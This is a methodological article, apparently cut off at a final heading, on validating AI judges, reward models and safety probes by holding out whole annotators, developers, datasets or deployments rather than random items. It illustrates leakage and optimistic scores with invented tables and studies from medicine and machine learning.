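# Validating automated raters of AI outputs on annotators, developers and deployments they were not fitted to

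## Automated raters, and why new items are not new sources

An automated rater is a model that scores or classifies the outputs of AI systems in place of a person. Developers use automated raters to decide which of two models answers better, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and to watch deployed systems for misuse. By comparison, human ratings are slow, and their cost grows with every output. To check a rater, a team usually collects human judgements on some outputs, sets some of those judgements aside, and measures how often the rater agrees with them. The judgements set aside usually involve the same annotators, models and datasets as the data used to build the rater. So a rater can pass by relying on something peculiar to that data, and then fail at another company or on another developer's models.

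### The kinds of rater

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions and the output to rate, often with a scoring guide (a rubric) and a few worked examples. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) formally defines it as a language model applied to an item joined to a context, so everything in the prompt is part of the rater. Teams mostly use prompted judges for evaluation, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) refers to hundreds of documented deployments.

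A fine-tuned judge also writes its verdict as text, but its weights have been trained further on examples of judgements. According to *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), the aim is to make verdicts more stable and consistent. However, fine-tuning may narrow the range of tasks the model can judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), whose experiments included one well-known fine-tuned judge, Prometheus 2, concluded that most specialised models are too limited to act as general-purpose judges.

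A reward model is a function $r_\phi(\text{prompt}, \text{response})$ with trained weights $\phi$. A discriminative reward model, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes as a base language model with a small scoring network on top, returns a single number. A generative reward model writes an assessment first, and *RRC* (2026) is one attempt to turn such assessments into usable rewards. With either kind, reinforcement learning pushes another model towards whatever scores highly, so errors in the reward model can become regular behavior in the model being trained.

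Classifiers give a label, such as harmful or harmless. Some take text as input. Others, called probes, take a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the text. Researchers first built probes to find out what information activations contain, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes became safety monitors. They are attractive because they need little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. But *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) points out that developers train a probe once for each model, task and numerical precision, which ties it closely to its training conditions.

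### Reference labels

Reference labels are the human or verifiable judgements used to check a rater. Norman and colleagues tested 21 prompted judges on three public datasets with different kinds of reference label. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairwise comparisons of answers, labelled with expert human preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one response is marked as better.

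Checking whether a judge gives the same verdict twice can't replace checking its verdicts against labels, because a judge can be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a repeat reliability above 0.95 but were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. They showed every pair in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would choose each position half the time. For Qwen 3 8B, each position's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from half. Swapping the order exposes this fault without labels, but most faults have no similar test.

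Labels from one source are also not enough to show how a judge will perform on another. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The gap is partly because MT-Bench measures preference and JudgeBench measures correctness, and partly because the judges' scores on MT-Bench are close together. Even so, validating Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench alone would have given a poor idea of how it compares with the other judges on JudgeBench.

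### Sources, and two ways to split the data

A source is a group of data with a common origin, such as one annotator, one developer's models, one dataset or one deployment. Items from a source resemble each other in ways that have little to do with quality. For example, an annotator may grade severely, a developer's models may often use bullet points, and a dataset may consist mostly of failures. An item usually belongs to several sources, because a model wrote it, an annotator labelled it and a dataset contains it.

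An item-level split shuffles all the items and sets aside, say, a fifth of them for testing. Every source can then appear in both the fitting data and the test data, so the test contains new items but no new sources. Statisticians in medicine have complained about this problem for years. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call it a misnomer to describe two randomly divided halves of a dataset as independent, even when no patient appears in both. A source-level split instead keeps all of one source's data out of fitting, and leave-one-source-out repeats this for each source.

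In an invented example, a team wants a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones, and it has two datasets of 1,000 responses each. Dataset A comes from an exercise in which testers tried to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving, and 950 of its responses are bad. Dataset B comes from a cooking assistant, and 950 of its responses are good. The team pools the two, shuffles them, sets aside 400 items and fits the classifier on the rest. The fitted classifier labels text about cooking as good and all other text as bad. Later the team tries it on dataset C, which contains responses from a tax-advice service, half of them good.

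| Dataset | Good | Bad | Verdict under the rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: provoked chatbot | 50 | 950 | all bad | 95% |
| B: cooking assistant | 950 | 50 | all good | 95% |
| C: tax advice | 500 | 500 | all bad | 50% |

The classifier is right about 95% of the time on the 400 held-out items but does no better than chance on C. There is no gap between performance on the fitting data and on the held-out items, the usual warning sign of overfitting, because the rule works equally well on both. More data of the same kind would not help, since a million items from A and B would only make the team more certain of the 95% figure. Looking at either dataset separately would have revealed the problem, because within each one the rule gives every item the same verdict and so cannot tell a good response from a bad one.

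Real classifiers pick up such cues. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) identifies features in classifiers of malicious prompts that mainly reveal which dataset a prompt came from, such as email formatting.

The closest real counterpart to the two-dataset example comes from radiology. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The trained network reached 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and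 0.733 within NIH. It scored 0.815 at a third system, in Indiana.

Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885). But Zech and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by drawing training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its home test set. A roughly tenfold difference in rates raised the home score, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

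Networks trained on one hospital alone scored 0.756 and 0.725 in Indiana, while the pooled network scored 0.815, so it may well have been the best of the three there. Pooling had not obviously made the model worse, but it had produced an untrustworthy test score.

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a classifier for childhood pneumonia whose inputs have no medical content, only properties of the image file such as its dimensions, size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sick and on healthy children) is 0.992 under an item-level split of the training pool, but 0.496 on the dataset's separate official test set.

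### The two errors in symbols

Let $f$ be the rater, $x$ an item, $y$ its reference label, and $\ell(f(x),y)$ a loss, for instance 1 when rater and label disagree and 0 when they agree. Suppose there are $N$ sources, and source $i$ produces labelled items according to a probability distribution $P_i$. The error on a new item from a known source, averaged over the sources, is

$$R_{\text{known}}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_i}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

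For the error on a new source one needs some notion of where sources come from. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, use a model with two stages: nature first draws a source $P$ from a population of sources $\mu$, and then draws items from $P$. (Their classifier also takes the unlabelled test data as a whole into account, a complication that an ordinary rater does not need.) The error on an item from a new source is then

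$$R_{\text{new}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

An item-level split estimates $R_{\text{known}}$, except that it gives larger sources more weight. People quote the result as if it were $R_{\text{new}}$. In the invented example, $R_{\text{known}}$ is 0.05, while the error on dataset C is 0.5.

$R_{\text{known}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ can differ even if the known sources are themselves draws from $\mu$, because the rater $f$ depends on data from those sources. If $f had been fixed before anyone saw the $N$ sources, $R_{\text{known}}$ would be an unbiased estimate of $R_{\text{new}}$, though a noisy one when $N$ is small, no matter how many items each source supplied. Using data from those sources to develop $f$ tends to make the estimate too optimistic. Holding out a whole source keeps $f$ independent of that source.

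$R_{\text{known}}$ is sometimes the right quantity to estimate. A company that will only ever rate one fixed model, on one kind of request and by the standards of the same annotators, will have no new sources. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) makes the equivalent distinction for patients. A model that will diagnose people who are not in its training data must be tested on new people, but a model that will forecast the course of a known patient's illness can be tested on later records from that patient.

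### Prompted judges have fitted parts too

A prompted judge can overfit even though nobody trains its weights on the team's own labels. A fitted part is anything about the rater that someone chose using labelled data, and a prompted judge tends to have several.

An automated rater's rubric is often fitted to a particular set of human ratings. *SPLICE* (2026) applies an automatic search to a judge's rubric, keeping changes that bring the judge's scores closer to the human ratings in a dataset called HelpSteer2. The optimised rubric tells the judge that low scores on two of the five criteria must not reduce the overall score. This may be sound advice about quality in general, or it may equally be a description of how HelpSteer2's annotators behaved. The 400 validation items also come from HelpSteer2, so results on them cannot distinguish between these explanations.

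Worked examples in the prompt can also be fitted. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that using examples drawn from 20 human-labelled samples raised agreement on the remaining 10 from 0.80 to 0.86. Some teams also correct the judge's raw scores, and the methods in *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) fit a separate correction function for each task. A cut-off between pass and fail also counts as fitted, as does the choice of judge model if it was chosen because it agreed better with the labels.

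Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) found that a prompted judge failed in this way in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. The judge scored how faithfully generated sentences reported the facts supplied. The researchers labelled 540 outputs themselves and repeatedly revised the prompt, running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, until the scores matched their labels more closely. They measured agreement by weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. DeepSeek's kappa was 0.555 on those 540 outputs but 0.350 on 108 others not used in the tuning. Kappa fell much less for other judges given the finished prompt, from 0.712 to 0.711 for Kimi K3 and from 0.776 to 0.755 for Claude Opus 5.

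A sample of 108 is small, and DeepSeek was also the weakest judge on the tuning sample, so overfitting may not be the whole explanation. The choice of judge still affected the results, since DeepSeek's scores implied a penalty for counterfactual inputs three to four times as large as Kimi's. The split was only by item, with the same annotators and the same nine text-generating models on both sides, so Kochelka and colleagues did not test whether the prompt would suit another team's annotators.

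*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on judging code quality, describes a larger fall. A judge prompt tuned on a small subset of repositories gave exactly the reference score 80% of the time on that subset, and 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. If the subset had 15 repositories (the report also gives the number as 10), agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. But senior engineers had scored only the subset, and a second model, adjusted to imitate them, supplied the reference scores for the rest. The items and, in effect, the annotator therefore changed together, and the figures cannot separate their effects.

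### Where the idea comes from

Holding out whole groups is an old precaution that several fields arrived at separately. In clinical machine learning it is called subject-wise cross-validation. Saeb and colleagues classified physical activities from smartphone sensors worn by 30 people. When they split the data by record, the error was about 2% even with only two people. When they split it by person, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30. Software has long made it easy to split by group. For example, *sklearn.model_selection.GroupKFold*, in the Python library scikit-learn, places each group in the test set exactly once.

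Medical statisticians call their version internal-external cross-validation. They develop a risk model on all hospitals, regions or studies but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each has been left out once. Researchers were slow to adopt it. *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* (Ahmed, Debray and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 15 articles that had pooled patient data from several studies, and found only one that rotated the omitted study. A later example from Collins and colleagues is a model of deterioration in Covid-19 patients, which its developers tested on each of nine UK regions in turn.

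Machine learning researchers have studied the same problem under the name domain generalisation, which means fitting a model on several related distributions so that it works on another one. Blanchard and colleagues credit the two-stage model of sources to work by Baxter in 1997 and 2000. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) make a version of the argument for language research in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*. They review four decades of that research and observe that how researchers split the data determines which form of generalisation they measure.

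Max Little, who reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, disputes that holding out groups is a cure. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, he argues that the underlying problem is the confound, which a different split can expose but cannot remove. If every healthy person in a study is younger than every patient, a model can predict diagnosis from age, and testing on new people from that study will not reveal it. Little also warns that holding out a whole person may remove part of the pattern the model needs, making the estimated error too high. He suggests running both kinds of split and, where their results differ unexpectedly, looking for the confound and fixing it.

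## Choosing which sources to hold out

The kind of source to hold out is the kind that will be new when someone uses the rater. A company that wants to score a competitor's models needs a test on a developer whose outputs were not in the fitting data. A test on new annotators would not show how well the rater works on a new developer's outputs. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) observe in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* that people often apply a medical risk model months or years after its development, in new hospitals, regions or kinds of patient. People reuse raters in much the same way, so the first step is to list the changes the rater will face.

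| New when the rater is used | Hold out | Claim the test can support |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator at the same firm | One annotator's labels | The rater agrees with annotators recruited and trained in the same way |
| Another labelling firm | All labels from one firm | It agrees with labels made under another firm's training and checks |
| Another developer's models | Every model from one developer | It works on developers it was not fitted to |
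| Another model family from a known developer | One family, in all sizes and versions | It works on new families from developers already in the data |
| The next release in a known family | The latest generation | It works on the next generation, if the change is no bigger than the last one |
| Data gathered by another team | One dataset and its close relatives | It works on data collected by another method |
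| New kinds of request | One prompt set, with all responses to it | It works on new requests to known models |
| Another company or product | All data from one deployment | It works on another customer's traffic |

Some of these tests are much easier to pass than others. In *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data*, de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021) distinguish validation at a later time, in another place, and in another domain, such as testing a model built in general practice on hospital patients. They call validation at a later time the weakest, since it usually involves the same team and a similar protocol.

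Holding out a model generation is the nearest equivalent for raters. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) fitted judges on responses from older, weaker models and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones, where they did worse. Both groups contained Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, so the experiment tested judges on newer releases from developers they were fitted to. Responses from a fifth developer's models could be easier or harder to judge. Several of the newer models were also much larger, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of age from that of size.

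Holding out a single model is usually too little, because other models from its family stay in the fitting data. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) studies how to choose a small set of test items that ranks language models as the full set would. Its main experiments held out individual models, but another chose the items using 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from other families. One fixed set of items gave a perfect ranking on five of nine measures but got most of the order wrong on two, with nothing to warn the user. Three models make only three pairs, so this is weak evidence about how often such failures happen. *ModelLens* (2026), a system for recommending models, moved 13 whole families into the test set, on the grounds that random splits and held-out datasets only test the same population of models.

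The choice of held-out annotators also affects the result. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found that algorithms that predict how individual people will label a text do better on annotators who tend to agree with others. A team that holds out only its most typical annotators will therefore overestimate how well its rater does on annotators in general. Holding out each annotator in turn avoids this.

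### Nested and crossed sources

Sources are nested when each smaller one belongs to a single larger one. Annotators are nested in labelling firms (if nobody works for two), and model generations are nested in families and developers. The unit to hold out is the largest one that will be new. Holding out one annotator leaves colleagues with the same training and guidelines in the fitting data. The smaller units are still worth checking. Debray and colleagues point out that researchers who pool medical studies usually treat a multi-centre study as one block, although a model's accuracy can vary between the centres.

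Developers and labelling firms are usually crossed, meaning that one firm labels outputs from several developers and several firms label the same developer's outputs. Suppose a team has outputs from developers A, B, C and D, labelled by firms X, Y and Z, with 100 items for each combination. Holding out developer A gives 300 test items and leaves 900 for fitting, but the fitting data still show how each firm grades, because all three firms labelled items from B, C and D. If firm X marks down long answers, the rater can learn to do the same, and its scores will then agree with firm X's labels on developer A's outputs. The result supports a claim about new developers whose outputs are labelled by a firm in the fitting data.

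To make both new at once, the team has to remove a row and a column:

| | Firm X | Firm Y | Firm Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | test | leave out | leave out |
| Developer B | leave out | fit | fit |
| Developer C | leave out | fit | fit |
| Developer D | leave out | fit | fit |

Each run now has 600 items for fitting and 100 for testing. The other 500 share either a developer or a firm with the test items, so they cannot go into the fitting data. Twelve runs are needed to test every combination once. In general, with $D$ developers and $F$ firms and equal numbers of items, the fraction left for fitting is

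$$\frac{(D-1)(F-1)}{DF}.$$

Each further kind of source multiplies this by another such factor. If the items also came from two prompt sets and the team wanted to test on a new one as well, only a quarter of the data would remain for fitting and about 4% for each test. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, consider this approach too restrictive once three or more kinds of thing are involved.

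Separate tests on new developers and new firms are easier to run, but they do not replace a joint test in which both are new. In *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions*, Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014) used a similar crossed table of drugs and proteins. They measured how often a model correctly ranked two drug–protein pairs by binding strength, where guessing would score 50%. On one dataset, the model scored 88.3% when the drug and the protein had both appeared in the fitting data, 86.1% for new proteins, 74.8% for new drugs, and 67.0% when both were new. In all eight of their comparisons, the joint test score was 6 to 12 points below the lower of the two single-test scores.

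Some of that gap arises because Pahikkala and colleagues fitted the model for the joint test on four ninths of the table, compared with four fifths for the other tests, and a model fitted on less data tends to do worse. In the invented example, the team can avoid this problem by using the 500 left-out items. It can also test the rater fitted on the 600 items against firm Y's and Z's labels for developer A's outputs (new developer, known firm) and firm X's labels for the outputs of B, C and D (known developer, new firm). If the team also sets aside a few items from the fitting cells, it can compare all four conditions using the same rater.

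### Hidden links between sources

A held-out source may still overlap with the fitting data, most simply through shared prompts. Teams often give the same public prompts to several developers' models, so holding out one developer can leave its prompts in the fitting data, alongside labelled answers from other models. Exact matching will find these prompts. To learn whether they matter, a team can score the rater separately on repeated and new prompts. Singh and colleagues did this with new responses to old questions and responses to unseen questions, and all their judges lost some accuracy on the unseen questions.

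Near-duplicates take more work to find. The usual check looks for runs of words that two texts share. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes searching a language model's training data for any eight-word run that also appears in a benchmark, and notes that this misses paraphrases and translations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also compares meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). A language model then reviews the pairs that pass a threshold on either measure and decides whether the overlap is serious enough to remove. The same procedure works between two sources of rater data. A team can also group similar items before splitting the data, so that they end up on the same side. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) provides software that does this for one or two kinds of source, given some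 measure of similarity.

*Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* shows how much similarity matters. It tested models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given molecule. One model had an AUC of 0.955 on the usual split, 0.724 on molecules absent from the fitting data, and 0.550, close to guessing, on molecules that were also dissimilar to those in the fitting data.

Labelling firms that share annotation guidelines are not fully independent sources. If one client wrote the guidelines for both firms, holding out one firm tests the automated rater on new annotators but not on new guidelines. Evaluators can check for this by requesting and comparing the firms' guidelines, then having both firms label the same sample of items. If annotators from different firms agree as closely as annotators from the same firm, the second firm is hardly a new source.

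Different datasets can be built in the same way. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained reward models on about 82,000 preference pairs from seven datasets. Four of the seven, with 73% of the pairs, belong to the Magpie series. Llama 3 models wrote all the responses in those four, and a single reward model, ArmoRM, labelled them. Holding out one Magpie dataset would leave responses from closely related models, labelled by the same reward model, in the fitting data. A table listing, for each dataset, who wrote the prompts, who wrote the responses and who labelled them will reveal most such links.

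*When Benchmarks Lie* also recommends training a classifier to tell the datasets apart. If it struggles, the datasets are probably too alike to count as separate sources. If it succeeds, they may still be related. The study's classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, yet two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, still seem to have helped each other. Accuracy on the held-out data was 71.1% when each was held out alone and 44.6% when they were held out together. The lower figure partly reflects a new kind of attack, because no other dataset of plain harmful requests remained in training. Repeating the test without the datasets suspected of being related is still the most direct way to find out how much they contribute to the result.

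Models from different developers can be related, because many companies build on another company's published weights. *LLMTrace* (2025), on detecting AI-written text, held out whole model families so that a detector could not learn a family's signature from related models. Its test model for the DeepSeek family was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained further on DeepSeek's outputs. If only DeepSeek's models are removed from the fitting data, any other Qwen models left in it are still related to the test model.

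Documentation often names the base model. When it doesn't and the weights are public, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical test of whether two models are related. Reordering a network's internal units doesn't change what it computes, so models trained from separate random starts are unlikely to share an order, while a fine-tuned copy keeps the order of its original. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the orders match. Among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 architecture, it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For models available only through their outputs, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares how often two models give matching answers with how often unrelated models do.

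Training on another model's outputs leaves no such trace in the weights, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately count two models linked only in this way as independent. The style of the text may still reveal the link. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same base model on responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3. A small text classifier could then identify which copy had written a new response 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A team could train a similar classifier on the developers in its fitting data and run it on the held-out developer's outputs. If it assigns nearly all of them to one known developer, that is a reason to look into how the model was made, but not proof that it was trained on that developer's outputs.

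A rater can be connected to a held-out developer through the model it is built on. One of the Skywork reward models is built on Llama 3.1 8B, so deleting every Llama response from its preference data would not make Meta's models new to it. Similarly, however a team divides its own labels, a prompted judge's developer will not be new to the judge. Judges can favor related models; Li and colleagues found a bias towards models trained on the judge's own outputs, and a smaller one when the judge was only from the same series as the model that wrote the training data. To check for such connections, a team can list the rater's base model, any model that wrote or labelled its training data, and the developers of these models, and mark each match with a held-out source. It should then report results for matched developers separately, or repeat the test with a rater built on other models.

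Finally, the rater's base model may have seen a public test set during pretraining. Such contamination can raise scores a lot, at least for models that answer questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on data that included three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on them, against 42.5% for a model fine-tuned on a similar amount of clean data. A judge that remembers the right answers would probably gain too when it marks responses for correctness. Teams with access to the training data can search it for overlaps, but most have no access, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that contamination of a base model often cannot be proven exactly. A more practical check is to write new items of the same kind, or find some published after the model's training ended, and see whether the rater does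 worse on them.

### Sources with one class or very few items

A source whose items all have the same label can reveal only one kind of error. Of the 17 held-out sources in *When Benchmarks Lie*, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. The main classifier was 99.6% accurate on Dolly, an all-benign dataset, but a classifier that labeled every prompt benign would have scored 100%. Results from such sources belong in separate columns, with detection rates for the all-malicious sources and false-alarm rates for the all-benign ones. Merging an all-malicious source with an all-benign one to compute an AUC would recreate the shortcut from the cooking-assistant example.

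Sources that lean heavily towards one label can make a test misleading even when it holds out something else. Ahmadian and colleagues found that a crude rule based only on how often each protein had appeared in positive pairs predicted drug–protein interactions about as well as advanced models did. Similarly, if a labelling firm fails nearly everything, a rater can score well on a new developer's outputs by predicting a fail for whatever that firm labelled. Ahmadian and colleagues' remedy is to build test sets in which each source has roughly as many positive as negative items.

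Very small sources give figures too noisy to interpret. An accuracy of 80% on 116 items, for example, has a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 87%. Debray and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without, and add that samples larger than this can still be imprecise. It can be reasonable to merge a small source with a larger one of the same origin. *When Benchmarks Lie* merges Gandalf, a set of 114 attempts to extract a password, into the much larger Mosscap, which has the same goal and system prompt. The 42 pairs from the smallest Magpie dataset could be merged with the other Magpie pairs for the same reason. Small sources with nothing in common are better reported separately, each with its interval, because a combined score would not describe any one of them.

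Merging also leaves fewer sources to compare. According to de Jong and colleagues, no available method can reliably estimate how much results vary between sources when there are fewer than ten, when some are small, or when the outcome is rare. A team with few sources will usually do better to label more items from the small ones than to merge them.

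## Running the held-out test step by step

Once a team has chosen what to hold out, it can run the leave-one-source-out loop. Each round is a fold. With $N$ sources, the procedure is:

1. Write down the metric, the passing rule and the full recipe for building the rater, including every choice that will depend on labels.
2. Remove everything that comes from source $i$, including any worked examples taken from it.
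3. Run the whole recipe on the other $N-1$ sources. Call the resulting rater $f_{-i}$.
4. Score source $i$ with $f_{-i}$, changing nothing, and record the result $m_i$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each source has been out once.
6. Report all $N$ results, each with an interval, and a summary such as the average and the worst. Apply the passing rule.
7. Run the recipe once more on all $N$ sources. This last rater is the one to use.

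Step 1 comes first because the choice of metric can decide the outcome. For the judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. A threshold of "at least 70%" is therefore unclear unless the team names the metric.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could replace human judges in checking a benchmark of sentence pairs. The models agreed with the majority of held-out human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But a panel of models flagged only 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% were of the kind it was meant to catch, and no model was better than a single human judge at finding those pairs. Someone choosing the metric afterwards could therefore have reported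 either a success or a failure. The study had set its rule in advance, including a minimum reliability for the human labels. A second dataset fell short of that minimum, so it did not count towards the verdict.

Step 7 produces a rater that nobody has tested. The $N$ results come from $N$ slightly different raters, so strictly they measure the fitting procedure rather than the final rater. The final rater is fitted to one more source than each of them, so it will probably do a little better than the results suggest, especially when $N$ is small.

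In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) measured how good such estimates are, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They set aside each source in turn, used the other four to estimate a classifier's AUC on a new source, and compared the estimate with the actual AUC on the source set aside. They did this with four kinds of classifier and two ways of averaging AUC over diagnoses, which gave eight comparisons between item-level and leave-one-source-out cross-validation. Item-level estimates were too optimistic by 0.04 to 0.18 on average, while the average error of leave-one-source-out estimates was between −0.03 and +0.01. The leave-one-source-out estimates varied more in seven of the eight comparisons, and their errors had a standard deviation of 0.14 for one neural network, but their overall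 error was smaller in all eight. These figures are rough because there were only five sources.

### Why rotate instead of splitting once

Medical statisticians call this loop internal-external cross-validation. The obvious alternative is a single geographical split, in which researchers build a model on some regions and test it on the rest. Collins and colleagues advise against a single split for most new models. It keeps data out of the final model, and researchers who dislike the result may be tempted to try another split. Rotating the held-out region also shows how much performance varies from place to place.

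Their Covid-19 example had 74,944 patients, and the model's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in all nine regions. Testing on any one region would have given nearly the same answer, but it took tests on several regions to show that. De Jong and colleagues found more variation with a simple model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, using data from 10,014 patients in 11 studies. Its AUC was 0.78 on one held-out study and 0.62 on another, though part of that spread is sampling noise because both estimates were imprecise. The predicted risks were about right on average over the 11 studies, but much too high in some and much too low in others.

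Collins and colleagues accept a single split when the dataset is very large and building the model repeatedly would take too many resources. Fine-tuning a large reward model a dozen times may qualify. One compromise is to hold out sources in groups, such as twelve datasets in four rounds of three, although each rater then learns from fewer sources than the final rater will.

Berg, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery*, carried out the whole procedure. They registered a protocol, divided 31,908 Norwegian operations into five clusters (four health regions and the private hospitals), and held out each cluster in turn. They tuned their machine-learning model separately within every fold. They then refitted the models on all the Norwegian data and applied them unchanged to patients in Sweden and Denmark. Their linear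 model predicted disability a year after surgery, on a scale from 0 to 100, with an average error of 12.4 points in the Norwegian folds, 13.3 in Sweden and 12.3 in Denmark. The error in the folds was therefore a good estimate of the error in the other two countries, but the test was fairly easy because the three registries collect data in similar ways and the researchers used only predictors available in all of them.

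### Refitting every fitted part

Teams using prompted judges are most likely to go wrong at step 3, because the judge's fitted parts are easy to overlook. Debray and colleagues warn that cross-validating only the finished model, without repeating the choices that led to it, gives overoptimistic results. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) likewise require validation to follow every step of development.

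Suppose a judge scores customer-support answers from 1 to 10, with a fixed prompt. A team has 100 answers from each of four developers' models, which annotators have marked as pass or fail. It needs a threshold at or above which the judge's score counts as a pass. Its passing rule is at least 80% agreement on average and at least 75% on every developer. These invented figures show agreement at three possible thresholds:

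| Developer | Threshold 6 | Threshold 7 | Threshold 8 | Best threshold on the other three | Held-out agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 78% | 7 | 88% |
| B | 89% | 87% | 77% | 7 | 87% |
| C | 88% | 87% | 79% | 7 | 87% |
| D | 66% | 80% | 90% | 6 | 66% |

The team first picks 7, the threshold that works best on all 400 answers. It then reports agreement for each developer as if that developer had been held out. The average is 85.5%, the lowest is 80%, and the judge passes.

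The leak occurred because the team used D's labels to choose the threshold. The judge overrates D's answers, so including those labels raised the threshold to 7. On A, B and C alone, a threshold of 6 does better (89% against about 87%). The team then used the same labels from D to measure agreement on D. When it chooses the threshold again in each fold, agreement on D falls to 66% and the judge fails. The average drops by only 3.5 points because the leak inflated agreement only on D, the unusual developer for which the team most needed an accurate figure. A threshold of 7 is still a sensible choice for the final rater, but a fifth developer whose answers the judge overrates would have had no influence on that choice.

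The same reasoning applies to the other fitted parts:

| Fitted part | What to do in each fold |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording and rubric | Write or optimise them again without the held-out source's labels |
| Worked examples | Draw them only from the remaining sources |
| Threshold | Choose it again on the remaining sources |
| Score correction | Refit it, including any averages used to rescale scores |
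| Choice of judge | Compare the candidates again on the remaining sources |

A prompt written by a person is the hardest part to redo. An automatic search can run again from scratch, but someone who has read developer D's failures can't forget them. The team can give each fold to someone who has not seen the held-out source, which is expensive, or write the prompt using a separate set of sources kept out of the test. If it does neither, it should report that the prompt was not refitted and that the results may overstate the judge's performance.

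Different folds may choose different judges. This is not a reason to override their choices, because the folds test the whole recipe, including the rule "use whichever judge agrees best with the labels". Frequent changes of winner suggest that the labels are not enough to tell the candidates apart. Efthimiou and colleagues recommend taking the simpler model when several perform about equally well, and a team could add that rule to its recipe.

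If the recipe picks the candidate that does best on unseen sources, each fold needs a smaller leave-one-source-out loop inside it. With six sources and five candidate reward models, each fold takes 25 fits to choose a winner and one more to refit it on the five remaining sources, for a total of 156 fits. Prompted judges need much less computation. As long as the candidate prompts are fixed, the team can run every candidate over all the items once, save the scores, and use them to choose a judge and a threshold in each fold.

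### Redesign, and a source kept until the end

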